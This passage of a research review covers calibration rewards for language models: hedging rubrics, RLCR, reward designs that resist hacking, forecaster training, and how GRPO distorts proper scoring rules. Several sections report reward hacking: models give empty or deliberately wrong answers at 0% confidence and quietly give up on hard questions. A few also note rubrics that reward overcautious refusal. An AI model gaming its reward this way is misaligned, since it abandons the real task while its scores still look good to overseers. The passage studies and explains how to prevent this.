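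### Rubrics that reward caution everywhere

Rewarding caution in every response could prevent false certainty, but it would also reward hedging on questions that have clear answers. If a right answer and an admission of uncertainty both earn five points, and a wrong answer earns nothing, the confidence threshold for answering is 5/5, or 100%. The model then has no reason to answer anything it is not completely sure of.

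ImpossibleRubrics includes 48 answerable questions to check for this. Twelve are straightforward. The other 36, such as a request for "every" item on a list that the documents give in full, resemble the impossible tasks. Three Claude models each wrote a rubric for every question, and a judge used each rubric to score a correct answer, a polished refusal and a confident wrong answer. The correct answer came first in all 144 cases.

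This rules out little beyond rubrics that reward refusal indiscriminately. The generic rubric that penalised hedging also passed on the answerable questions where Qin and colleagues tried it, although it did badly on the impossible ones. The refusals were fixed in advance rather than written to suit a particular rubric. When the researchers asked a model to write refusals that would score well, it gave the correct answer instead in 11 of 36 cases. They also did not test whether the instruction to reward faithful use of evidence made rubrics overcautious.

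Medical rubrics provide some indirect evidence. In HealthBench's headache example, the judge decides what hedging is appropriate, and the credit doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Safety disclaimers became more common when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical tasks. These disclaimers may sometimes have been useful, since the criteria asked for them, but they reveal little about what the model believed.

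Other developers try to remove credit for caution. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining rubrics, has a language model look for criteria that an evasive response could pass. The model is instructed to object to criteria that reward "I don't know", and even to one that requires a response to label its assumptions. It is also instructed to object to "Does not fabricate data", because a response that says nothing would pass, and to prefer a criterion that requires using the values supplied in the prompt. This makes sense when the prompt supplies the values. When the needed value does not exist, as in the ivermectin question, following these instructions would remove a criterion that favors the honest answer.

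Whether caution deserves credit depends on the question. A criterion can reflect this only if its author knows what the evidence supports or if grading takes the actual outcome into account. The certificates in ImpossibleRubrics provide that knowledge of the evidence, but producing them took considerable work. The researchers drafted them from sources, ran an automated audit and then inspected all 169 by hand.

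### An honest number in misleading prose

A scoring rule avoids the choice between rewarding caution and rewarding decisiveness, because the honest number is best whether it is 55% or 99%. But it scores only the number. Consider two endings to the interest-rate forecast:

> Everything points to a cut, and only a severe shock could prevent one. Probability of a cut: 70%.

> Nobody can really know what the bank will do. Probability of a cut: 70%.

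Both answers give the same probability, so they earn the same Brier reward whatever the bank does. A reader who remembers the words but not the number would be nearly certain of the outcome after reading one answer and would get no forecast from the other. The Brier reward is also the same for 70% and 70.0%, though the decimal place suggests a precision that the forecaster may not have.

A Brier reward alone does not favor either ending, so the model's earlier habits may persist or its wording may drift. Any other reward that responds to style will then determine which one the model learns. If the developer adds a rubric with a point for decisive writing, the model can earn that point by making its prose more certain while still reporting an honest number. This is the reverse of the earlier combination of cautious words and an inflated number, and checking the number's calibration would not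 detect it.

The facts a response includes can mislead in the same way. The model might report 70% honestly but mention only the falling inflation and the two supportive board members, leaving out the weak currency. Every sentence would be true, but the explanation would still make a cut look more likely than 70%.

Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a model answers every question wrongly but has no calibration error because it attaches 0% confidence to each answer. The confidence scores are an adequate warning only for users who pay attention to them, and the researchers point out that some users disregard low confidence. For those users, it would be better to withhold the answer.

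To detect a mismatch between a model's wording and its numerical confidence, a developer has to measure the wording separately. One way is to use a judge like the one in *MetaFaith* (2025), which rates how assertive a statement sounds on a scale from 0 to 1.

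## Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

A model that answers a history question chooses both the answer and its confidence in it, whereas a forecaster cannot choose whether the central bank cuts rates. Choosing the answer gives the model a second way to raise its Brier reward. If it honestly reports a probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is −p(1 − p). This is −0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but 0, the best possible reward, for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get a perfect reward on every question by writing nonsense and honestly stating 0% confidence in it.

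Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took a model they had already trained to answer questions correctly and continued training it on the Brier reward alone. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and expected calibration error were both a perfect 0.

### A point for being right

Their remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds one point for a right answer:

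R = y − (q − y)².

At a stated confidence of 70%, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49. For a model with belief p, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The reported confidence affects only the squared gap, so reporting it honestly is still best and earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If it assigns a 60% chance to "1912" and a 30% chance to "1913", then with honest confidence "1912" earns 0.36 on average, "1913" earns 0.09, and deliberate nonsense earns 0.

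However, the incentive to improve is weaker on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Both improvements would add 0.1 under plain right-or-wrong marking.

### What RLCR did to calibration and accuracy

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer on incomplete evidence. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. They trained a comparison model with a reward based only on whether the answer was correct, and repeated the experiment with 15,000 maths problems.

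| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Right or wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Maths | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
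| Maths | Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | Right or wrong | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The model trained on right-or-wrong marks stated 90% to 100% confidence for almost every answer, so its confidence did not indicate which answers were right. On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point.

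Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always reports 62% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.235, which alone accounts for most of the fall from 0.37 to 0.21. The model also learned to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, but only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69.

A model can also have a low calibration error by accident. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, all the methods answered about 90% of the questions correctly, so the model that always claims near-certainty looked well calibrated.

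A developer could instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to predict when its answers are right. On maths, this worked better than RLCR, with the same calibration error and an AUROC of 0.78. When both systems were trained on HotpotQA and tested on datasets they had not seen, RLCR did better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. RLCR also needs only one model.

The reward improved calibration much more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave the right-or-wrong model that instruction, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the right-or-wrong model's, and its responses became less than half as long.

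RLCR also improved calibration in other models, but by different amounts. On HotpotQA, it cut the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar datasets, Qwen2.5-7B still often gave contradictory answers to the same question in separate attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

### When a wrong answer pays better

The bonus for being right has to be large enough compared with the penalty for misjudged confidence. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the weight of the Brier term, so the reward is y − 2(q − y)². The honest report is still the best report for any given answer, but it now earns

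p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

If the model has a 30% chance of solving a question, attempting it and reporting its confidence honestly earns an expected reward of 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12. Giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with 0% confidence, earns 0. The model therefore gets more reward from a deliberately wrong answer whenever its chance of solving the question is below 50%. In general, if the Brier term has weight k, this happens when the chance is below 1 − 1/k. With a weight of 1 or less, it never happens.

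Adding one point to the log reward for a right answer fails more badly, because the log penalty has no limit. At a stated confidence of 1%, a right answer earns 1 − 4.61 = −3.61 and a wrong one earns −0.01. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt under each scheme. Throwing the question away earns 0 under all of them.

| Chance of solving the question | Brier alone | RLCR | RLCR with double Brier weight | Log reward plus one point |
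|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues tested the log version on a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next. Few of these predictions can reach a 65% chance of being right, the point above which an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a wrong answer given with 0% confidence. The model soon gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% under RLCR. This did not happen on HotpotQA, where the log version reached 59.5% accuracy.

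Tan and colleagues did find collapses on ordinary datasets with the smaller model Qwen2.5-3B. Their clearest case is a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question. A question is easy if both needed paragraphs remain, and harder if one or both are gone.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
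| RLCR with double Brier weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log reward plus one point | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With double Brier weight, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, consistent with the formula. Some responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. This selective loss is easy to miss because the model still answers many easy questions and its calibration looks good. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy might even rise during training while the model stops trying to answer some of the questions.

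The formula does not predict how far the collapse will go. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult maths problems, both faulty rewards drove accuracy to essentially zero at every level of difficulty. On another maths set, BigMath, doubling the Brier weight did almost no damage, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. This is possibly because a 32% average can combine problems the model nearly always solves with problems it almost never solves, and giving up on the second group barely lowers accuracy. The model also has to produce the throwaway response during training before that response can be reinforced. Tan and colleagues leave open the question of when the collapse occurs.

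### Which rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards avoid the problem. They describe a reward by two functions of the stated confidence: f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one. They call the pair non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- f rises with confidence and g falls.
- For any given answer, the honest confidence has the highest expected reward.
- When confidence is honest, the expected reward rises with the chance of being right.

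A weaker version of the definition allows ties. Right-or-wrong marking meets only this weaker version, since it is indifferent to the stated confidence.

Their main theorem reduces all this to a simple check. If f and g are smooth, a pair meets the weaker version exactly when there is a weight v(q), never negative, for which

f′(q) = (1 − q)·v(q), g′(q) = −q·v(q), and f(0) ≥ g(0).

If the weight is positive everywhere, the strict version also holds. The two slope equations make the reward proper because, at q = p, the expected gain from raising the report slightly, p·f′(p), cancels the expected loss, (1 − p)·g′(p).

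The inequality deals with deliberate wrong answers. As the chance of being right goes up, an honest model's expected reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at confidence p. This difference is smallest at zero confidence, because f rises and g falls as confidence increases. So a developer with a proper reward only has to check that a right answer at 0% confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one.

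RLCR only just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at 0% confidence. The Brier reward alone fails because, at that confidence, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Doubling the Brier weight in RLCR also fails, since a right answer then earns 1 − 2 = −1. The log reward fails with any finite bonus for correctness, but a developer can scale the log reward down until the remaining risk is negligible. Tan and colleagues divided it by about 5.3, which makes the scheme safe for all confidences above roughly 0.5%, and found no loss of accuracy from hacking.

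### Averaging over abstention thresholds

The same family of rewards can be derived from the announced penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. Suppose the model states its confidence without knowing t, and the program treats the answer as given if the confidence is above t and as declined otherwise. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the resulting score over thresholds, with any non-negative weights, gives a reward that is non-hackable in at least the weak sense. Conversely, every such reward is an average of this kind plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, with the amount for right answers at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

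A model cannot gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. That answer counts as declined at every threshold and earns 0. An honest answer counts as given only at thresholds below the model's belief, where its expected reward is positive.

Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which punishes confident errors much more severely than RLCR does.

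In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built their rewards on this idea and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the improvement in the ratio of accurate to hallucinated answers, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5. On SimpleQA's factual questions, which are far from the training material, their model's calibration error was about as low as those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers. Evidently, a small model can learn to judge how much it knows even when it knows little. The larger models had not gone through this training, so the comparison is better evidence of the training's value than of the limits of large models.

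### Choosing which way to err

All strictly non-hackable rewards have the same ideal response, but trained models fall short of it, and the rewards differ in how they penalise this. If a model's belief in its answer is 0.7, RLCR takes off 0.04 on average for reporting either 50% or 90% instead of 70%. The equal-weight reward takes off 0.05 for 50% and 0.13 for 90%. Tan and colleagues also constructed rewards that penalise underconfidence more than overconfidence. One of them takes off 0.024 for 50% and 0.018 for 90%.

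They ranked eight rewards by tolerance of overconfidence, from right-or-wrong marking (the most tolerant) to the equal-weight reward (the least), and trained models on each. Less tolerant rewards generally led to less overconfidence across several datasets and three models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where many responses had an invalid format and counted as wrong. A developer who considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence can therefore choose a proper reward that discourages it.

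A non-hackable reward doesn't guarantee good answers, though. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5-3B reached 33% accuracy on easy problems with the equal-weight reward, compared with 53% under right-or-wrong marking and 51% under RLCR. Part of the reason may be that when an answer has a small chance of being right, improving that chance raises this reward only about half as much as it raises RLCR's.

### Keeping the confidence reward away from the answer

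Another way to prevent deliberate wrong answers is to fix the answer before the confidence reward applies. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question and then state its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. They rewarded only the confidence, using a log reward with the extreme values clipped. The model therefore can't answer wrongly on purpose to earn a better confidence reward, so the reward doesn't need a bonus for correct answers.

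With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the training reduced calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, calibration error did not improve (0.28 before and 0.29 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The training cannot make the answers themselves any better.

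Damani and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on HotpotQA, applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence of a model already trained for accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that right-or-wrong training may make a model a poor starting point for learning about confidence, or that learning to answer and to judge confidence together improves both.

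In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) kept both kinds of learning but gave each its own reward. One reward, for correctness, updates only the reasoning and answer, and the other updates only the stated confidence. Under RLCR, a single reward updates the whole response. A right answer earns 0.99 with 90% confidence and 0.36 with 20%, so an update can discourage sound reasoning just because a poorly chosen confidence followed it.

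Part of their case for separation is a proof that, for an overconfident model, the update that raises accuracy conflicts with the update that reduces calibration error. The intuition is that right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so making confident responses rarer also makes right answers rarer. But the proof treats the accuracy that confidence has to match as a fixed target, and RLCR doesn't. For a model that always says 90%, RLCR's Brier term subtracts 0.01 from the reward for a right answer and 0.81 from the reward for a wrong one, so it favours right answers too.

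The experimental evidence is stronger, though also mixed. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and with a right-or-wrong reward. When both models had to state their confidence, the RLCR model was less accurate on AIME 2024, a maths competition (32.8% against 40.0%), and on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test (26.7% against 32.0%). But AIME has only 30 problems, and the RLCR model was more accurate on three of the five maths tests, averaging 56.5% across all five against 57.4%. The right-or-wrong model averaged 60.4% when it did not have to state its confidence, so that requirement may explain much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy.

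The separated method avoided this problem. It averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.13, slightly below RLCR's 0.14. When Ma and colleagues kept their rewards but removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled to 0.26.

The confidence reward is not proper. It is minus the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target, which blends whether this response was right with the share of right answers among all the responses sampled for the question. Suppose the two count equally, the group was right 70% of the time, and the model's belief in its own answer is also 70%. The target is then 85% if the answer is right and 35% if it is wrong, and the expected reward is highest when the model reports 85%. Measured calibration was still good, perhaps because about 120 steps of training were too few for the model to learn this exaggeration. The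 method doesn't require the absolute gap, so a developer could reward the confidence with a Brier term instead.

### Rating the reasoning, and rating several answers

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model to state its confidence that its reasoning is sound, as well as its confidence in the answer. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a penalty. If the answer is right, the penalty is 0.4 times the squared gap between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it is 0.15 times the square of the reasoning confidence. The penalties are meant to discourage high confidence in an answer that rests on shaky reasoning.

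These additions make the reward slightly improper. When the model's belief is 70%, it does best by reporting about 67% for the answer and 58% for the reasoning. An honest attempt still earns more than giving up on the question, so the only harm is that the model mildly understates its confidence.

For Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths, RL-ARC had a calibration error of 0.18 on maths tests, compared with 0.22 for RLCR and 0.40 for right-or-wrong training. On other subjects the figures were 0.16, 0.20 and 0.50, in the same order, and accuracy on maths was 56.5%, 54.8% and 56.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RLCR lowered maths accuracy more, from 59.5% to 52.1%, and RL-ARC recovered a little over half of the loss. Together with the results of Ma and colleagues, this suggests that the accuracy lost with RLCR varies from negligible to several points, even though the ideal response under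 its reward loses none.

Lee and Lee also shuffled RL-ARC's stated confidences at random among the responses, which kept their overall distribution but removed any link to individual questions. The Brier score on maths rose only from 0.23 to 0.25, which matches RLCR's score without shuffling, while right-or-wrong training scored 0.41. As on HotpotQA, most of the benefit came from lower overall confidence.

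A single answer with 40% confidence doesn't show what the other 60% might be. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers to each question, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing blood, the model might answer tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. Each answer therefore earns a full point if it is right and incurs a third of a Brier penalty, which is well within the safe range. A third guess with a 10% chance of being right, given at 10% confidence, still adds 0.07 to the reward on average.

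On a dataset of medical diagnoses, the sets of three answers contained 0.77 right answers on average and took 510 tokens. Three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR contained 0.65 on average and took 1,378 tokens. But the first answer in the set was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model.

On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the calibration error of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Lower totals would have earned a higher reward, but the model seldom produced them, so training had few chances to reinforce them.

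### Small models and answer keys

All the models in these training experiments had between about 2 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect similar results from larger models but could not test this. A larger model may judge its own answers better, but Damani and colleagues suspect it would also be more likely to exploit a faulty reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

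The rewards also need an answer key during training, which rules out forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Even with a key, exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, and a model trained on it will learn to understate its confidence in such answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted trivia answers whose word overlap with the key exceeded a threshold, but this can accept some wrong answers. To avoid such errors, Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers.

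When the evidence cannot settle a question, "There is not enough information" could count as a right answer that deserves 100% confidence or as a failure to answer. Tan and colleagues leave this choice open. If the response is marked wrong, RLCR rewards a guess with honestly low confidence at least as much as that response.

Finally, the reward treats each answer as either entirely right or wrong, as the announced penalties do. A whole biography gets one mark and one confidence score, so the model isn't rewarded for indicating which date is uncertain.

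## Training forecasters on resolved events

A forecast can be scored once the event it predicts has resolved. A developer can then use the Brier reward without the bonus for being right, because a forecaster cannot choose which event it is scored on. The practical difficulties are finding enough questions, keeping the outcomes hidden from the model, and learning from outcomes that are partly luck. A standard step in GRPO can also remove the incentive to report honestly, even though the Brier reward is proper.

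### Finding questions and hiding the outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues used the Brier reward to train a forecaster, a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. A second experiment added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles.

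The main danger is a leak, where the model's memory or the articles it is given reveal the outcome. Leaks inflate test scores, and in training they can also teach overconfidence. If some articles reveal what happened, near-certain forecasts earn the best rewards on those questions, and the model may become just as certain about questions whose outcomes haven't leaked.

Some leaks come from the choice of questions. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in April, including one that asks whether a minister will resign before June. That question can only have resolved by April if the minister resigned, so a model could learn to predict yes on questions of this form. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also used OpenAI's o3 to flag articles containing information that should not have been available yet, and they made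 every test forecast later than the last training outcome. They trained on each question once, in date order, because on a second pass the model would already have learned the outcomes.

A live system avoids the problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs daily. It searches 72 websites for candidate questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a given day. A language model removes questions that have no checkable outcome, are not meaningful or are unsafe to publish. About 2,050 remain each day, and the system selects 500, balanced across subjects.

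The agent then searches the web and gives a probability for each question, and the system stores the whole attempt. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, leaves out any question whose outcome it cannot retrieve, computes the rewards and updates the model. All three open models that Han and colleagues trained improved in accuracy, probability scores and calibration over successive rounds. However, questions that resolve within a day give little practice at forecasting months ahead.

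AlphaBet, the system that Ye and colleagues built, instead trains on past events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, on 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The model could run calculations and search and read a stored archive of news, but only articles dated on or before the forecast date. Because the articles were stored copies, later edits to a web page could not leak information to the model. The model forecast most events on several dates, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks, and each forecast received its own reward.

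### Responses without a usable probability

Models sometimes omit the probability or write something a program cannot read, so the developer must choose a reward for such responses. A reward of −0.25 suits an honest model that declines to answer, but it is risky because an overconfident model can average less than that and would then gain by omitting the probability. Turtel and colleagues gave these responses −1 in training, the lowest reward any real forecast can receive, and used −0.25 only for evaluation.

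Ye and colleagues also gave unusable answers the lowest possible forecasting score and subtracted a further penalty for the invalid format. They prove that such penalties do not change the best forecasting strategy if a model can follow that strategy while using the required format.

Turtel and colleagues also found that training could cause responses to switch between English and Chinese within a sentence or break off mid-word. They added penalties for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations, and their scorer could also add a bonus for a good explanation. These additions do not change the best probability to report as long as they do not depend on either the outcome or the reported probability.

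### How well the trained models forecast

Turtel and colleagues tested their models on 1,265 Polymarket questions. The two trained models in the table used the larger question set. ReMax is a reinforcement learning method that compares each reward with a baseline. Its result combines seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
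| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax model did better than o1, a leading reasoning model of the time that was probably 10 to 100 times larger. Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the market. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the ReMax model made $52 on bets that cost $433. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The model evidently had some information that those prices didn't reflect, although its forecasts were worse than the market's overall.

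AlphaBet's test covered 230 events from March to May 2026. Most had more than two possible outcomes, so Ye and colleagues added up the squared errors across each event's outcomes. This score runs from 0 to 2 and is not comparable with the one above. Training improved it from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 scored by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model before any forecasting training. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771.

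To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues collected the articles the agent had found before and after training and gave them to models that could not search. The articles found after training improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. It also scored 0.035 better with no articles.

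More than half of the reporting gain therefore didn't depend on the evidence. That part may reflect better base rates or just less extreme numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that training can get credit for correcting a distortion that a simpler adjustment of the output would fix.

Forecasting each event on several dates also helped. A model trained on one date per event scored 0.668 and fell furthest behind on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Carrying notes from one date to the next did not help, possibly because training did not reward notes for improving later forecasts.

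A smaller model can forecast about as accurately as a larger one at much lower cost. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a trained 35-billion-parameter search agent had an error score of 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. The agent cost about one cent per question, compared with about 24 cents for Claude. The most reliable gains were in calibration and in how often the agent submitted a forecast.

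Prediction markets still outperform the models in these comparisons. Every model Ye and colleagues tested had a worse log score than the crowd's forecast on the same date. The trained model's probability for the actual outcome was, on a geometric average, about two thirds of the crowd's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was about 70% of the crowd's, and the untrained model's was about half.

Calibration is closer to the market's level. On 126 simulated Polymarket questions, the agent that Chai and colleagues trained was right about as often as the market when it was at least 70% confident.

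The crowd is a demanding benchmark because a market price combines the views of many people who have money at stake and can use any source, while AlphaBet's agents could search only English-language news. The models that Ye and colleagues compared with the crowd date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. None of these studies compared models with individual expert forecasters, who would be easier to beat than a market if pooling forecasts makes them more accurate.

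### How GRPO can undo a proper reward

In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division gives different questions updates of similar size. For forecasts, however, the standard deviation depends on the outcome, and dividing by it removes the information that makes the reward proper.

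Suppose an event has a 70% chance given what the model knows, and the model samples two reports, 69% and 71%. The table shows how the 71% report fares.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group average | +0.006 | −0.014 | 0 |
| After dividing by the spread | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Before the division, the larger loss in the rarer case exactly cancels the smaller gain in the common one, so reports don't tend to move away from 70%. After the division, the gain and the loss are equal in size, and the higher report does better on average because the event is more likely than not.

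The same thing happens wherever the reports are. Let p be the chance of the event given what the model knows, and suppose the sampled reports cluster near q. Take one report that lies a small distance d above the group's average. The Brier reward changes with the report at a rate of 2(1 − q) if the event happens and −2q if it does not. The report's reward therefore differs from the group's average by about 2(1 − q)d or −2qd. Averaged over outcomes, this is

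p·2(1 − q)d − (1 − p)·2qd = 2(p − q)d.

Higher reports gain when q is below p and lose when it is above p, so training moves the reports towards the honest probability.

Now let s be the standard deviation of the reports. The standard deviation of the rewards is then about 2(1 − q)s if the event happens and 2qs if it does not. Dividing by it leaves d/s in the first case and −d/s in the second, and the average becomes

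p·(d/s) − (1 − p)·(d/s) = (2p − 1)d/s.

The current report q no longer affects whether higher or lower reports score better. If p is above one half, higher reports score better wherever the current reports cluster, so training pushes them all the way to 100%. If p is below one half, training pushes them to 0%.

The linear reward discussed earlier, which equals the probability given to what happened, has the same slope of 2p − 1. In effect, the division turns the Brier reward, the log reward, and any other smooth proper rule into the linear reward, because it cancels the rule's own slope. With only two reports in a group, the equivalence is exact however far apart they are, because the better report always gets +1 and the worse one −1.

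Bereket and Leskovec (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* with a more general argument. They show that the division weights each outcome in approximately inverse proportion to the spread of rewards it produces. When reports gather above 50%, the rewards are more spread out if the event does not happen, so the penalty for overconfidence counts for less. This makes the reports more extreme, which widens the difference in spread and weakens the penalty further.

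Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of outcomes. They prove that, for large groups, each update pushes the reports towards an altered target instead of the true probabilities. The target divides each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event with reports clustered near q, the target works out as

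pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

With p and q both at 70%, the target is about 84%. Once the reports reach 84%, the target is above 92%, so it keeps moving ahead of the reports. Their proposition therefore agrees with the derivation above, and expanding its implied update gives the same factor of 2p − 1.

The proposition also shows that the harm disappears when every outcome produces the same spread of rewards, because the target is then the true probability. This happens on a yes-or-no question when the reports are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as they might be early in training. With three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes, so it doesn't always cause overconfidence.

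All of this assumes that the responses in a group share one outcome, as forecasts of the same event do. The result doesn't carry over directly when a model answers a question and states its confidence, because some sampled answers may be right and others wrong.

### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect in a simulation. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own random chance of a "yes", and drew a single outcome for each question. A minimal model chose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. They then trained Qwen3-4B on real experiments in which biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down individual genes. Qwen3-4B estimated the probability that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in the cell. Both the simulation and the Qwen3-4B training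 used the log reward.

| Task | Method | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Simulation | GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Gene experiments | GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene experiments | GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO drove every report to 1% or 99%, depending on which side of 50% the true chance lay, as the derivation predicts. When true chances are distributed evenly between 0 and 1, such reports miss the observed frequency by about 0.24 on average, and the measured error was 0.239. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning methods that don't divide by the spread of rewards, also produced well-calibrated models.

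Bereket and Leskovec analysed the Brier reward but did not train on it. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on both rewards, with and without the division. The following table gives the results on AlphaBet's test events, where lower Brier scores and higher log scores are better.

| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.01 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.52 |
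| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.13 |
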